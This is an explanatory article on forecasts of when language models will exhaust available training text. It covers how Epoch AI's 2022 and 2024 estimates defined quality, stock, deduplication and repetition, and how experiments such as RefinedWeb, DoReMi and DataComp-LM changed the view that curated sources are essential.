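# Quality thresholds and the definition of usable text in forecasts of training data exhaustion

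## How a forecast of text exhaustion works

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, most of it from the public web. Developers have enlarged these collections with almost every new generation of models, much faster than people produce new text. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the year in which the largest models will need all the text that exists.

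Two of these forecasts, both from the research group Epoch AI, disagree. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected training datasets to reach the size of the world's stock of high-quality text in about 2024. Two years later, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2028, mostly because it had changed its mind about which text a model can usefully learn from. The supply of writing had barely changed. The group now counted carefully filtered web pages as good text, which by its own estimate made the stock five times larger, and it allowed for training on the same text more than once, which added another factor of two to five. Both dates come from fairly simple arithmetic, but some of the terms it uses need explaining first.

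### Tokens and training datasets

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI equates one token with 0.8 of an English word, so a book of 100,000 words comes to about 125,000 tokens. The conversion is loose because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, split it differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, puts the training dataset at 12.5 trillion tokens by the model's own tokenizer and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion by any other tokenizer in its comparison. A difference of a fifth matters little when estimates of the stock of text can be off by a factor of ten. The unit is still worth checking, because the 2022 forecast counts words and the 2024 forecast counts tokens.

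A training dataset is the text that a developer assembles for one model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of openly documented models whose training dataset holds 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), went through this dataset once. One full pass is called an epoch. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, a little short of a full epoch. A developer with less text than the training run calls for can train on the same documents for a second or third epoch.

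### Common Crawl, duplicates and the indexed web

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages that a nonprofit of the same name has been building since 2008. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. It also says that more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from the archive. The nonprofit releases a new crawl about once a month, and the one for November 2026 contains 2.2 billion pages.

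Common Crawl's archive grows faster than the amount of distinct text in it, because the crawler revisits pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages, about a third, had addresses that were new to the archive. Villalobos and colleagues used a figure of one half in 2022. Even a new address may lead to text already in the archive, since websites copy one another and generate thousands of pages from one template.

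Developers therefore deduplicate their data by finding identical or nearly identical documents and keeping one copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses two methods. The first finds any run of 50 or more tokens that appears word for word in two documents and deletes it from one of them. This misses pages that differ in a few details, such as a flight advertisement repeated with different cities, months and countries. The second method catches these by breaking each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and dividing the number of runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either. If this fraction is high, the method compares the two texts more closely and removes one if they are more than 80% alike.

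Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times in C4, a widely used dataset that Google made from Common Crawl. Models they trained on the deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well as models trained on the original, and recited memorized passages about a tenth as often. This is a good reason to leave duplicates out of the stock. How much this removes depends heavily on the starting pool. Near-duplicates made up only 3% of the documents in C4, but C4 comes from a single crawl and its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. In *Olmo 3*, deduplication removed three quarters of the web documents, reducing them from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The remaining tokens are unique tokens, each counted once however often a model trains on it.

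The 2024 forecast starts from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, which is larger than the sample of the web in Common Crawl. Nobody outside the search companies knows its size very well. Google says its index covers "hundreds of billions of webpages" and other content. In The Capitol Forum's *101823 USA v Google PM* (2023), a hearing transcript from the US government's antitrust case against Google, a lawyer suggested to a witness that the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020, and the witness answered "maybe." For their 2022 estimate, Villalobos and colleagues assumed tens of billions of pages with 500 to 50,000 words each, which gave a total of between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion words before any adjustment for quality.

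### Stock, demand and the year they cross

A forecast of exhaustion compares a slowly growing stock of text with a fast-growing demand for it, and estimates the year in which the two will be equal. The stock grows slowly because it depends on how many people are online and how much they write. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all language data was growing by about 7% a year in 2022, and expected the rate to fall toward 1% by the end of the century.

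Demand means the size of the largest training dataset. Epoch AI finds that language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year, but this rate depends on which models are included. Epoch's table lists GPT-3 at about 370 billion words or tokens in 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 36 trillion in April 2025, a growth rate of only about 2.5-fold a year.

Increases in computing power drive this growth. Developers measure computing power in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a training run), and the amount used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training is "compute-optimal" when it produces the best model possible with a fixed number of FLOP, which takes about 20 tokens per parameter. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) still uses this rule, giving a model with 1 billion parameters 20 billion tokens.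 A developer who follows the rule enlarges the model and the dataset in proportion, so the dataset grows with the square root of the FLOP, or about 2.2-fold a year.

At any of these rates, datasets grow much faster than a stock that grows by 7%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world holds 100 trillion tokens of text and adds 5% a year, while the largest training dataset has 10 trillion tokens and doubles every year. After three years, the dataset has 80 trillion tokens and the stock has 116 trillion. After four years, the dataset would need 160 trillion tokens but the stock would have 122 trillion, so the text runs out during the fourth year.

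Because demand multiplies each year, even a large error in the stock shifts the date when demand reaches it by only a few years. If the stock in the example were twice as large, the date would be roughly one year later, since demand doubles in that time. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in its 2022 work to 300 trillion tokens in 2024, and this thirtyfold increase delayed the projected date by about four years.

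### Where quality enters

The example has so far treated every token as fit for training. In practice, developers discard much of the text they collect, such as spam, error messages, keyword lists and machine-generated filler. The quality threshold is the minimum quality a document needs to be included in the training dataset. A forecast that applies the threshold counts only the documents that meet it, but counts every token in them. This reduces the stock of text without changing demand.

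A pass-or-fail threshold is a crude way to treat quality. It counts a token from a page that barely passes the same as a token from a textbook, and it excludes a page that barely fails, although a model might well learn something from that page. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether a large enough dataset could make up for poor quality. They gave separate exhaustion dates for high-quality and low-quality text partly because they had found no research on this trade-off.

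"The stock of text" can refer to three quantities. The raw stock is all the text estimated to exist in a source, before any filtering. The usable stock is what remains after removing duplicates and documents below the quality threshold. The effective stock is the usable stock multiplied by a factor that accounts for the value of training on the same text more than once. If several epochs on the same text improve a model as much as training on three times that amount of fresh text, the factor is three.

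In the invented example, suppose that one token in five survives deduplication and filtering, and that repeating the surviving tokens triples their value for training. The raw stock of 100 trillion tokens then becomes a usable stock of 20 trillion and an effective stock of 60 trillion.

| Years from now | Largest training dataset | Raw stock | Usable stock | Effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
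| 0 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 105 | 21 | 63 |
| 2 | 40 | 110 | 22 | 66 |
| 3 | 80 | 116 | 23 | 69 |
| 4 | 160 | 122 | 24 | 73 |

All amounts are in trillions of tokens. Demand overtakes the usable stock soon after the first year, the effective stock during the third and the raw stock during the fourth. The world and the demand for text are the same in every column, but the dates differ by more than two years. Villalobos and colleagues defined the size of a dataset in 2022 as the number of unique words in it, which doesn't fit the last column, where repetition counts toward the supply. Demand there has to mean the amount of fresh text that a training run of a given size requires, whether the developer meets it with new documents or with further epochs over old ones.

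These quantities are easy to confuse because published figures for different kinds of stock can look alike. Epoch AI says that Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, and its 2024 forecast gives an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. The two figures are close by coincidence. The first is a raw count for one archive, while the second is an estimate for the whole indexed web, reduced by a quality filter and then increased to allow for repetition.

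The two forecasts also treat non-public text differently. The 2022 estimate of all language data made some allowance for phone calls, text messages and video meetings, while the 2024 forecast counts only public text. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens and messaging apps about as much again. Adding both to the high estimate for the indexed web would give 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the crossing by about a year and a half. They thought it unlikely that anyone would train on all of this non-public text, because doing so would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, competing companies control it, and much of it is probably worse than ordinary web text.

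### What "exhausted" means

The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest training run would use a dataset as large as the entire stock of usable text. Unlike oil, text is not used up, so every page remains available to any number of developers after that date. If two companies each trained on a different half of the stock, they would together have used all of it, but they would not have exhausted it in this sense because neither dataset was as large as the whole stock.

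Training datasets can keep growing after that year, but only as fast as people write. In the 2022 projections of Villalobos and colleagues, the demand curve follows the stock of text once it reaches it. Models can also improve without more text. Epoch AI considers a developer who has reached 300 trillion tokens and keeps adding parameters but not data, a strategy it calls undertraining. It estimates that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, after which the gains level off.

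## The 2022 split between high-quality and low-quality text

In July 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, argued on the discussion forum LessWrong that a shortage of text would soon hold language models back. The post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, starts from a formula that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had published with its model Chinchilla. DeepMind's researchers had trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted an equation to the results. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the equation is

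$$\text{error} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 remains however good the model is, because language is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021), had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the parameter term 0.05 and the data term 0.25. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have removed only the 0.05, so most of the possible improvement had to come from more text. Nostalgebraist then searched published descriptions of training datasets but found them too vague to determine how much text was left.

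In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues made separate numerical forecasts for high-quality and low-quality text. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the summary on Epoch AI's website, they name nostalgebraist's post as the background to these forecasts.

### Quality as a property of the source

To decide what counted as high quality, Villalobos and colleagues examined three datasets that developers were already using: The Pile, an open collection from the research group EleutherAI; MassiveText, on which DeepMind trained Gopher; and the dataset behind PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The Pile has 22 components, which fall into a few broad groups (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021).

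| Share of training text (%) | The Pile | MassiveText | PaLM's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 28 | 58 | 27 |
| Books | 15 | 27 | 13 |
| Scientific papers | 27 | – | – |
| Code | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| News | – | 10 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Forums and conversations | 7 | – | 50 |
| Court opinions, patents and other text | 14 | – | – |

A dash means the dataset has no separate category for that kind of text. MassiveText, for instance, contains scientific papers, but they are among its web pages.

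Villalobos and colleagues thought that, for most of these sources, somebody had already judged the text useful or good before a developer collected it. Peer reviewers approve scientific papers, a community of editors maintains Wikipedia, and users of sites such as Reddit vote for the web pages they like. The working definition therefore counted text as high-quality if it came from a source that had passed such a filter. Because this test ignores the wording of individual documents, a dull, error-ridden journal article counts as high-quality, while an excellent essay on a personal website doesn't unless enough people have recommended it.

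### Nine trillion words of high-quality text

The estimate of the high-quality stock uses separate counts of code, papers and books. For code, Villalobos and colleagues used two archives of public software. GitHub had stored 21 terabytes in an Arctic vault, and Software Heritage held 13 billion files, or 65 terabytes at 5 kilobytes each. Much of a software repository is a record of old versions, so they treated only about a quarter of the total as actual code, based on the GitHub files in MassiveText. Although code doesn't consist of ordinary words, they counted 200 billion "words" per terabyte, as for English. These inputs give roughly 1 to 3.3 trillion words. Their stated range is wider, from 0.32 to 4.2 trillion, and its upper end matches the count for all 21 terabytes, including old versions.

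The number of words in scientific papers was easier to estimate. An earlier study estimated that there were 114 million English-language scientific articles on the web in 2014. Since then, the Web of Science index had grown by half, from 55 million papers to 82 million, so the forecasters increased the 114 million by the same proportion, to about 170 million. At 6,000 words each, these papers contain about 1 trillion words, which the forecasters used as the upper end of a range starting at 0.6 trillion.

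Nobody knows how many books exist in digital form, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number in two ways. Publishers brought out about a million books in 1996, and growth of 4% a year would have raised this to 2.6 million by 2021. With steady 4% growth, the total published so far is the latest year's output divided by the natural logarithm of 1.04, or about 25 times that output. This gives some 66 million books, of which they assumed 2% to 20% were available digitally. One of them wrote in the appendix about the publishing figure, "I don't trust this estimate." They also looked directly at digital collections. Amazon's Kindle store had 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive had 20 million books, which suggested a total between 10 and 30 million. They averaged the two estimates, multiplied by 100,000 words per book, and got 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words.

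Code, papers and books together contain between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues did not count news, Wikipedia, forums or good web pages for this purpose. Instead, they assumed that code, papers and books make up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, which was roughly their share in existing training datasets. Dividing by this share gives a range of 3 to 23 trillion words, but only if all the extremes coincide. They treated each range as a probability distribution, which makes that unlikely, and estimated 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens), with an interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion words. They assumed that the stock would grow by about 4% a year.

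More than half of this stock is extrapolated using the recipes in the table above. Code, papers and books make up about 50% of The Pile and 30% of MassiveText, the two ends of the assumed range, but only 18% of PaLM's dataset. If the forecasters had used the PaLM figure alone, the same counts would have given an estimate of about 20 trillion words.

The proportions in a training mixture are also a doubtful basis for estimating how much text exists, because developers choose them to get a better model. They repeat some sources and use little of others. Wikipedia makes up 0.2% of the tokens in MassiveText but 2% of Gopher's training tokens, while code makes up 18% of the tokens in MassiveText but 3% of the training tokens. Rae and colleagues chose the proportions for web pages, books and news by trying seven mixtures and keeping one that performed well across their tests. If they had found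 that Gopher learned better with fewer books, the 2022 forecast's method would have given a higher estimate of how many good web pages exist.

### The "low-quality" stock is all recorded language

For the larger stock, Villalobos and colleagues built five models of how much language people produce and store, then combined them.

| Model | Main assumptions | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech and writing | People produce 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and digital devices record 0.5% to 50% of them | 160,000 to 2.6 million per person per year |
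| Internet users | The average user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | About 50 to 500 trillion a year for 5 billion users |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs account for 5% to 40% of the internet | 8.9 to 110 trillion a year |
| Indexed web | Tens of billions of pages have 500 to 50,000 words each | 10 to 1,000 trillion in total |
| Common Crawl | Each monthly crawl has 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text, half of it new | 8.3 to 44 trillion a year |

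The assumptions behind these figures are rough. The estimate for platforms starts from 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube each minute, 500 million tweets a day and 7.5 million blog posts a day. The paper notes that some of these numbers were several years old. The estimate for internet users is based on the reasoning that five ten-word text messages a day already come to almost 20,000 words a year, and that a professional writer can produce a 100,000-word book in six months.

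The combined estimate is 740 trillion words, but the interval runs from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion, a factor of about a thousand. The top end comes from recorded speech. At 2.6 million words per person per year, 8 billion people would add more than 20,000 trillion words annually, so less than four years of recordings would reach the upper bound. Most of that would be private conversation, which no developer could download. The indexed web and Common Crawl are much closer to what a developer could obtain, and their figures are far lower.

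None of the five models excludes good text. An article from a scientific journal, a newspaper report and a page of spam all count if they are on the indexed web. The forecast's low-quality stock is therefore the total stock, which is what Villalobos and colleagues call it when they describe their method in the summary. The results there and in the paper are nevertheless labelled "low-quality," and the caption of the paper's table of the five estimates mislabels the stock too. Subtracting the 9 trillion words of high-quality text from the 740 trillion total would lower it by only about 1%. The distinction does change what the later date means, because the text left after a developer had used up the high-quality stock would include a great deal of competent writing that no editor, reviewer or crowd of voters had singled out.

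### The exhaustion dates

Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways. The historical projection extends the past growth of training datasets. The compute projection calculates the compute-optimal dataset size from the Chinchilla results and a forecast of the computing power available for training. They added the second because computing power had grown abnormally fast over the previous decade, and they doubted that datasets could keep growing at the pace this had allowed. The table gives their median dates with 90% intervals in decimal years, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

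| | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality stock | 2024.5 [2023.5; 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2; 2025.3] |
| "Low-quality" stock | 2032.4 [2028.4; 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6; 2048.9] |

The choice of projection changes the exhaustion date for high-quality text by only a few months, because the largest datasets were already so close to 9 trillion words that their growth rate hardly mattered. The compute projection grows more slowly and puts the date for the larger stock eight years later. The intervals for the two stocks don't overlap under either projection. Removing the requirement that sources pass a filter makes about 80 times more text available.

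Villalobos and colleagues are less consistent in the text than in the table. They write in the summary that high-quality text will run out "before 2026," in the conclusion that it will run out "by 2026," and elsewhere that it will run out between 2023 and 2027. These dates all loosely fit the table, but the median there is 2024, and 2026 lies just beyond the late end of both intervals. For the larger stock, they give a range of 2030 to 2040 in the conclusion and 2030 to 2050 in the summary.

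### Hard cases for the definition

A web page that Reddit users have upvoted counts as high-quality text. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, by following links from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, and Gao and colleagues used the same minimum for part of The Pile. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) identified pages that appeared in both GPT-2's training text and OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. Of those that came from news sites with a published rating for factual reliability, at least 12% were from sites rated low or mixed. At least 3% of all OpenWebText pages came from links shared in forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. GPT-2 was trained on at least 40,000 pages shared in one of the restricted forums, r/The_Donald. Upvotes show that a page pleased the people who saw it, so a page shared in a conspiracy-theory forum can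 qualify by pleasing conspiracy theorists.

Almost half of Gopher's training text came from web pages that had passed no such filter. Rae and colleagues decided against selecting pages by Reddit links or by resemblance to Wikipedia because they feared that either method would remove some dialects and groups of writers. They used simple rules instead. For example, a page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words and contain at least two of eight very common English words, including "the" and "with." These pages are not high-quality text by the 2022 definition, although that definition was based on three datasets that included MassiveText, Gopher's training data. Rae and colleagues also compared their web pages with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 gigabytes from each collection, and the model trained on their own pages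 did better on all three of their tests. The samples were small, but the result was available a year before the forecast and is direct evidence against judging a page by who recommended it.

Some books have never been approved by an editor, although books seem like the safest category because a publisher normally has to accept them. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found that BookCorpus, a collection used to train several early language models, consisted of free books from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors, where no editor had to approve them. At most 7,185 of its supposed 11,038 books were unique. The Pile includes an enlarged version with 17,868 books. It leaves out fan fiction, of which the web has hundreds of gigabytes, only because Gao and colleagues found other text easier to obtain. Under a strict reading of the definition,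 a self-published novel and a piece of fan fiction both fail, but the calculation of the stock includes the novel once it is on sale in the Kindle store and leaves out the fan fiction.

Gao and colleagues describe all 22 parts of The Pile as high-quality, but they filtered its conversations by different standards. They took up to three answers per question from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and required at least three upvotes for each. This works reasonably well for popular questions, but a correct answer to an obscure question may never get three upvotes, and that is probably the answer a model can't learn anywhere else. The Pile also contains comments from the technology site Hacker News, whatever their score, and 16 years of chat logs from support channels for the operating system Ubuntu, with only the automatic messages removed.

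For code, the gap between the definition and the calculation is large enough to measure. Gao and colleagues treated GitHub stars, which work much like upvotes, as a sign of quality and collected only repositories with more than 100 stars. They gathered 631 gibibytes of text, drew a random sample of 95 gibibytes, and left further quality filtering for later. At the forecasters' rate of 200 billion words per terabyte, the 631 gibibytes come to about 135 billion words. Villalobos and colleagues applied no such filter when they counted code, and their lowest estimate is 320 billion words. Some of the difference arises because The Pile also excluded very large repositories and files, but a count that followed the definition would probably still have found much less high-quality code.

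Developers also select pages that resemble trusted sources. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages approved by Reddit users from random pages in Common Crawl, and kept mainly the pages that resembled the trusted ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and compared its scores with human judgments. Its scores for 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from unreliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. A page can apparently resemble carefully edited text without having been edited that way. Gururangan and colleagues add that researchers often call text "high-quality", usually with Wikipedia as the example, without defining the term.

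### Circularity and the authors' caveats

Villalobos and colleagues came close to defining quality by use when they described high-quality text as "the kind of data commonly used to train large language models." This definition makes the forecast partly circular. Sources count as high-quality because developers use them, and the high-quality stock is running out because developers have used most of the text in those sources. If developers start to train on other text, that text also becomes high-quality, so the stock grows and the exhaustion date becomes later, even if nobody has written anything new.

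Developers often stopped collecting text when they had enough, not when they had tried everything available. To get web pages for The Pile, Gao and colleagues divided the addresses in Common Crawl's archive into 3,679 parts and processed 22 of them, chosen at random. They then set their quality filter to keep 24% of the text because this gave them the amount they wanted. Other settings they considered would have kept between 6% and 59%. The 22 parts yielded 227 gibibytes. At the same rate, the whole archive would have yielded about 38,000 gibibytes, or some 8 trillion words, which is nearly the entire high-quality stock in the 2022 forecast. Many pages recur from one crawl to the next, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. But this estimate covers only English pages, and a looser setting would have kept more of them. The amount of web text in The Pile reflected what EleutherAI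 needed in 2020, and it is very weak evidence of how much good web text there was.

There was a little independent evidence that carefully chosen sources make better training text. Gao and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 40 gigabytes from a different dataset: The Pile, unfiltered Common Crawl, and CC-100, a version of Common Crawl filtered by its resemblance to Wikipedia. The model trained on The Pile was clearly best at predicting Wikipedia articles, but The Pile contains Wikipedia and gives it extra weight. In a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, the model trained on The Pile was right 50.1% of the time and the one trained on CC-100 49.7%. The model trained on unfiltered text did worst on both tests, so filtering clearly helped. It was less clear whether books and papers were better than well-filtered web pages, because the other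 two models scored almost the same on the novels.

Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the effect of data quality on performance was one of the things crucial for predicting how much text models need, but that they didn't understand it well enough to make detailed forecasts. In the summary, they called their assumptions "unrealistic," because the dates hold only if the trends in producing and using text continue and nobody finds a much more efficient way to learn from it. They thought somebody might, since text had never been scarce before and researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently. Some had already begun to train models on text written by other models. Members of the Epoch AI team gave a combined estimate of only about 20% for the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040, even though their median date for exhausting the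 high-quality stock was less than two years away.

The summary also contains a caveat that applies only to high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers might accept somewhat worse text in exchange for more of it, or might train programs to find the good documents in poor sources. In either case, a document's source would no longer determine whether it was usable, and the estimate of 9 trillion words would be far too low. Within seven months, another group had built RefinedWeb, a dataset made entirely from filtered web pages, and models trained on it did better than models trained on The Pile.

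## Why quality stopped being a matter of source

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was based on the premise that models learn more from curated sources, such as books and scientific papers, than from ordinary web pages. It also assumed that no number of web pages could replace curated text, so the supply of curated text would limit the size of a good training dataset.

Epoch AI later described its 2022 stock as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated text. If a fixed fraction s of a dataset must be curated and only C tokens of curated text exist, the dataset can't be larger than C/s tokens. With 5 trillion curated tokens and a required share of one half, the limit is 10 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's 2022 estimate.

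Experiments in 2023 undermined the claim that web pages can't replace curated text. Later work showed that the advantage of curated text depends on how well a developer has filtered the web pages it is compared with.

### The RefinedWeb experiment

Penedo and colleagues (2023) needed trillions of tokens to train a family of models called Falcon. They doubted that anyone could collect that much curated text, so in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* they tried to do without it.

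"The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" describes a pipeline that extracted the text of pages in Common Crawl, dropped sites on a blocklist of adult content and kept the pages in English. The pipeline then applied hand-written rules like those Rae and colleagues had used for Gopher, and removed duplicates in two stages, building on the methods of Lee and colleagues. Apart from the blocklist, none of these steps depended on who had published or recommended a page. The pipeline yielded about five trillion tokens.

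"The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" compares RefinedWeb with other datasets by training models with 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and models with 3 billion on 60 billion tokens. At each size, only the training text differed. The Pile was the curated dataset, and the others came from the web. The models had to choose between answers to questions about everyday situations, physical common sense and science, without seeing any worked examples first.

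| Training text | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters (%) | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| OSCAR, 2021 version | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| RefinedWeb before deduplication | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| RefinedWeb before rules and deduplication | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| OSCAR, 2022 version | 52.7 | 55.9 |

RefinedWeb beat The Pile by 2.8 points with the smaller models and 1.9 with the larger ones. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a later report on the same project, treats differences of up to about 1.4 points as possible noise, so both leads are probably real. RefinedWeb's small lead over C4 is inconclusive. C4, which Google made in 2019, beat The Pile by 2.3 and 1.7 points, so a web dataset at least as good as The Pile on these tests had existed for three years when the 2022 forecast appeared.

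The Pile scored lower partly because it was less thoroughly cleaned. When Penedo and colleagues filtered and deduplicated it in the same way, the gap at 1 billion parameters shrank from 2.8 points to 1.0, which is within the noise. The experiment is good evidence that clean web pages can match clean curated text on tests of this kind, but much weaker evidence that they are better.

The Falcon team also trained models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, replacing between 1% and 100% of the RefinedWeb text with books, technical writing or conversations, all cleaned in a similar way. None of the three raised accuracy significantly at any share. Accuracy fell noticeably once books or technical writing made up more than half of the text, probably because either category is less varied than the web. Conversations did less harm, perhaps because they contain questions, answers and instructions,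 as the tests do. The books all came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly offers older, out-of-copyright works, so the result may not hold for modern textbooks.

### More web pages in The Pile

Other evidence came from changing the proportions of The Pile itself. In May 2023, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, described a way to choose these proportions without consulting the tests that a model would later take. They first trained a small reference model on The Pile's usual mixture. They then trained a second model of the same size, called the proxy, and repeatedly compared its prediction errors with those of the reference model on each of The Pile's 22 components. In simplified form, the method solves

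$$\min_{\text{proxy}} \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_{i=1}^{22} \alpha_i \left(\text{proxy error}_i - \text{reference error}_i\right)$$

where α_i is the share of component i and the shares add up to one. If the proxy is far behind the reference model on some component, it evidently has something left to learn there, and the share of that component rises. Text that is very easy or almost random produces only a small gap, so its share falls. The average shares over the whole run become the recipe for a much larger model.

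Xie and colleagues count 24% of The Pile's usual recipe as web text, made up of pages from Common Crawl and pages linked from Reddit. When they used a proxy model with 280 million parameters to choose the mix, this share rose to 71%, and with a 1-billion-parameter proxy it rose to 45%. They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on each recipe and tested them on five tasks, mostly answering factual questions. Average accuracy was 20.0% with the usual recipe, 26.6% with 71% web text and 22.4% with 45%. The model trained on 71% web text took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the usual recipe gave after 200,000.

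The same model also predicted text from all 22 components better, including those it had seen much less of. Papers from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, had fallen from 10.5% to 0.4% of its training data, yet it predicted them better than the model trained on the full share. Wikipedia's share had fallen too, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz partly based on Wikipedia, rose from 25% to 35%.

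These results favor web text less uniformly than the totals suggest. The totals count pages linked from Reddit as web text, but these pages were curated text under the 2022 definition because users had voted for them. They account for almost all of the increase in web text in the 45% recipe, rising from 12% to 33%. Common Crawl pages rose only from 11% to 12%, while abstracts of medical papers rose from 8% to 15%. Only the recipe from the smaller proxy relied heavily on Common Crawl, at 61%. When Xie and colleagues applied the method to the collection Google had assembled for its GLaM model, the resulting mix was 51% web pages but still included 22% conversations and 17% books.

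*RegMix* (2024) supports the case for Common Crawl with a different method. The researchers trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures of data, then compared how well the models predicted various kinds of text with how well they did on other tasks. Skill at predicting The Pile's Common Crawl pages had the strongest correlation with performance on most of the tasks, perhaps because these pages cover so many subjects. The researchers had expected Wikipedia to show the strongest correlation, since many of the tasks draw on it.

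### A definition based on training results

*Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's second forecast, no longer defines quality by source. Under its definition, one dataset is higher in quality than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model.

Under this definition, quality is a property of a whole dataset, and a page is good only to the extent that it improves the dataset. The first clear explanation of photosynthesis is useful, but the thousandth adds almost nothing. Quality is also a matter of degree, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, whereas under the old definition a source either passed a filter or didn't. Researchers can now use experiments to correct wrong guesses about which text is good.

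Human ratings of text quality can be a poor guide to how well models trained on that text perform. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) compares collections of web text in 11 languages and finds that the collections people rated higher did not produce better models, even when every model had trained on the same amount of text. CC-100 produced the best results, but it probably had an advantage because the researchers started from a model already trained on it.

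Quality also varies a great deal within a single source. *SampleMix* (2025) trained a program to grade individual documents and found that books and arXiv papers scored well, as expected, but a substantial part of Wikipedia scored badly. The low-scoring articles that the researchers read included very short entries, incomplete text and formatting errors. Source remains a useful clue to quality, but a filter that grades each document can drop the bad articles and keep the good ones.

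### Vagueness and the choice of tests

Villalobos and colleagues concede that their definition is vague. It doesn't specify the size of the model, the tests or how much better the results have to be. A research team can settle these details for a given comparison. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers trained models of the same size on the same amount of text from each of several datasets and scored them on a fixed set of tests. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on their main set of tests, compared with 35.3 for RedPajama and 35.0 for Dolma, which both include curated sources, and 34.2 for C4.

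The ranking can still change with the tests. On a larger set of tests from the same project, Dolma came out slightly ahead of RedPajama. The differences are small, and the researchers say they couldn't properly measure how much scores vary from one training run to the next, so the order of these two datasets may be due to chance.

I would be more serious if the tests systematically favored one kind of writing.

 

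One concern about the best filter in *DataComp-LM* is that it may partly select text that looks like an exam. The filter was a classifier that scored pages by their resemblance to two collections of examples, one of machine-written responses to requests and the other from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples were mainly instructions, questions and answers, with little that resembled an encyclopedia or a book. Models trained on the selected pages scored 41.0, against 35.7 when the classifier looked for pages resembling Wikipedia, but many of the tests also consist of questions.

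*DataComp-LM* ruled out the simplest form of this problem, that the models had memorized the answers, by deleting questions from two of the tests wherever they were found in the filtered pages and training again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on one test and from 77.9 to 78.4 on the other. The style of the filtered text could still have given the models an advantage, which a developer building a chatbot may welcome. The amount of usable text in a forecast therefore depends partly on what people want models to do.

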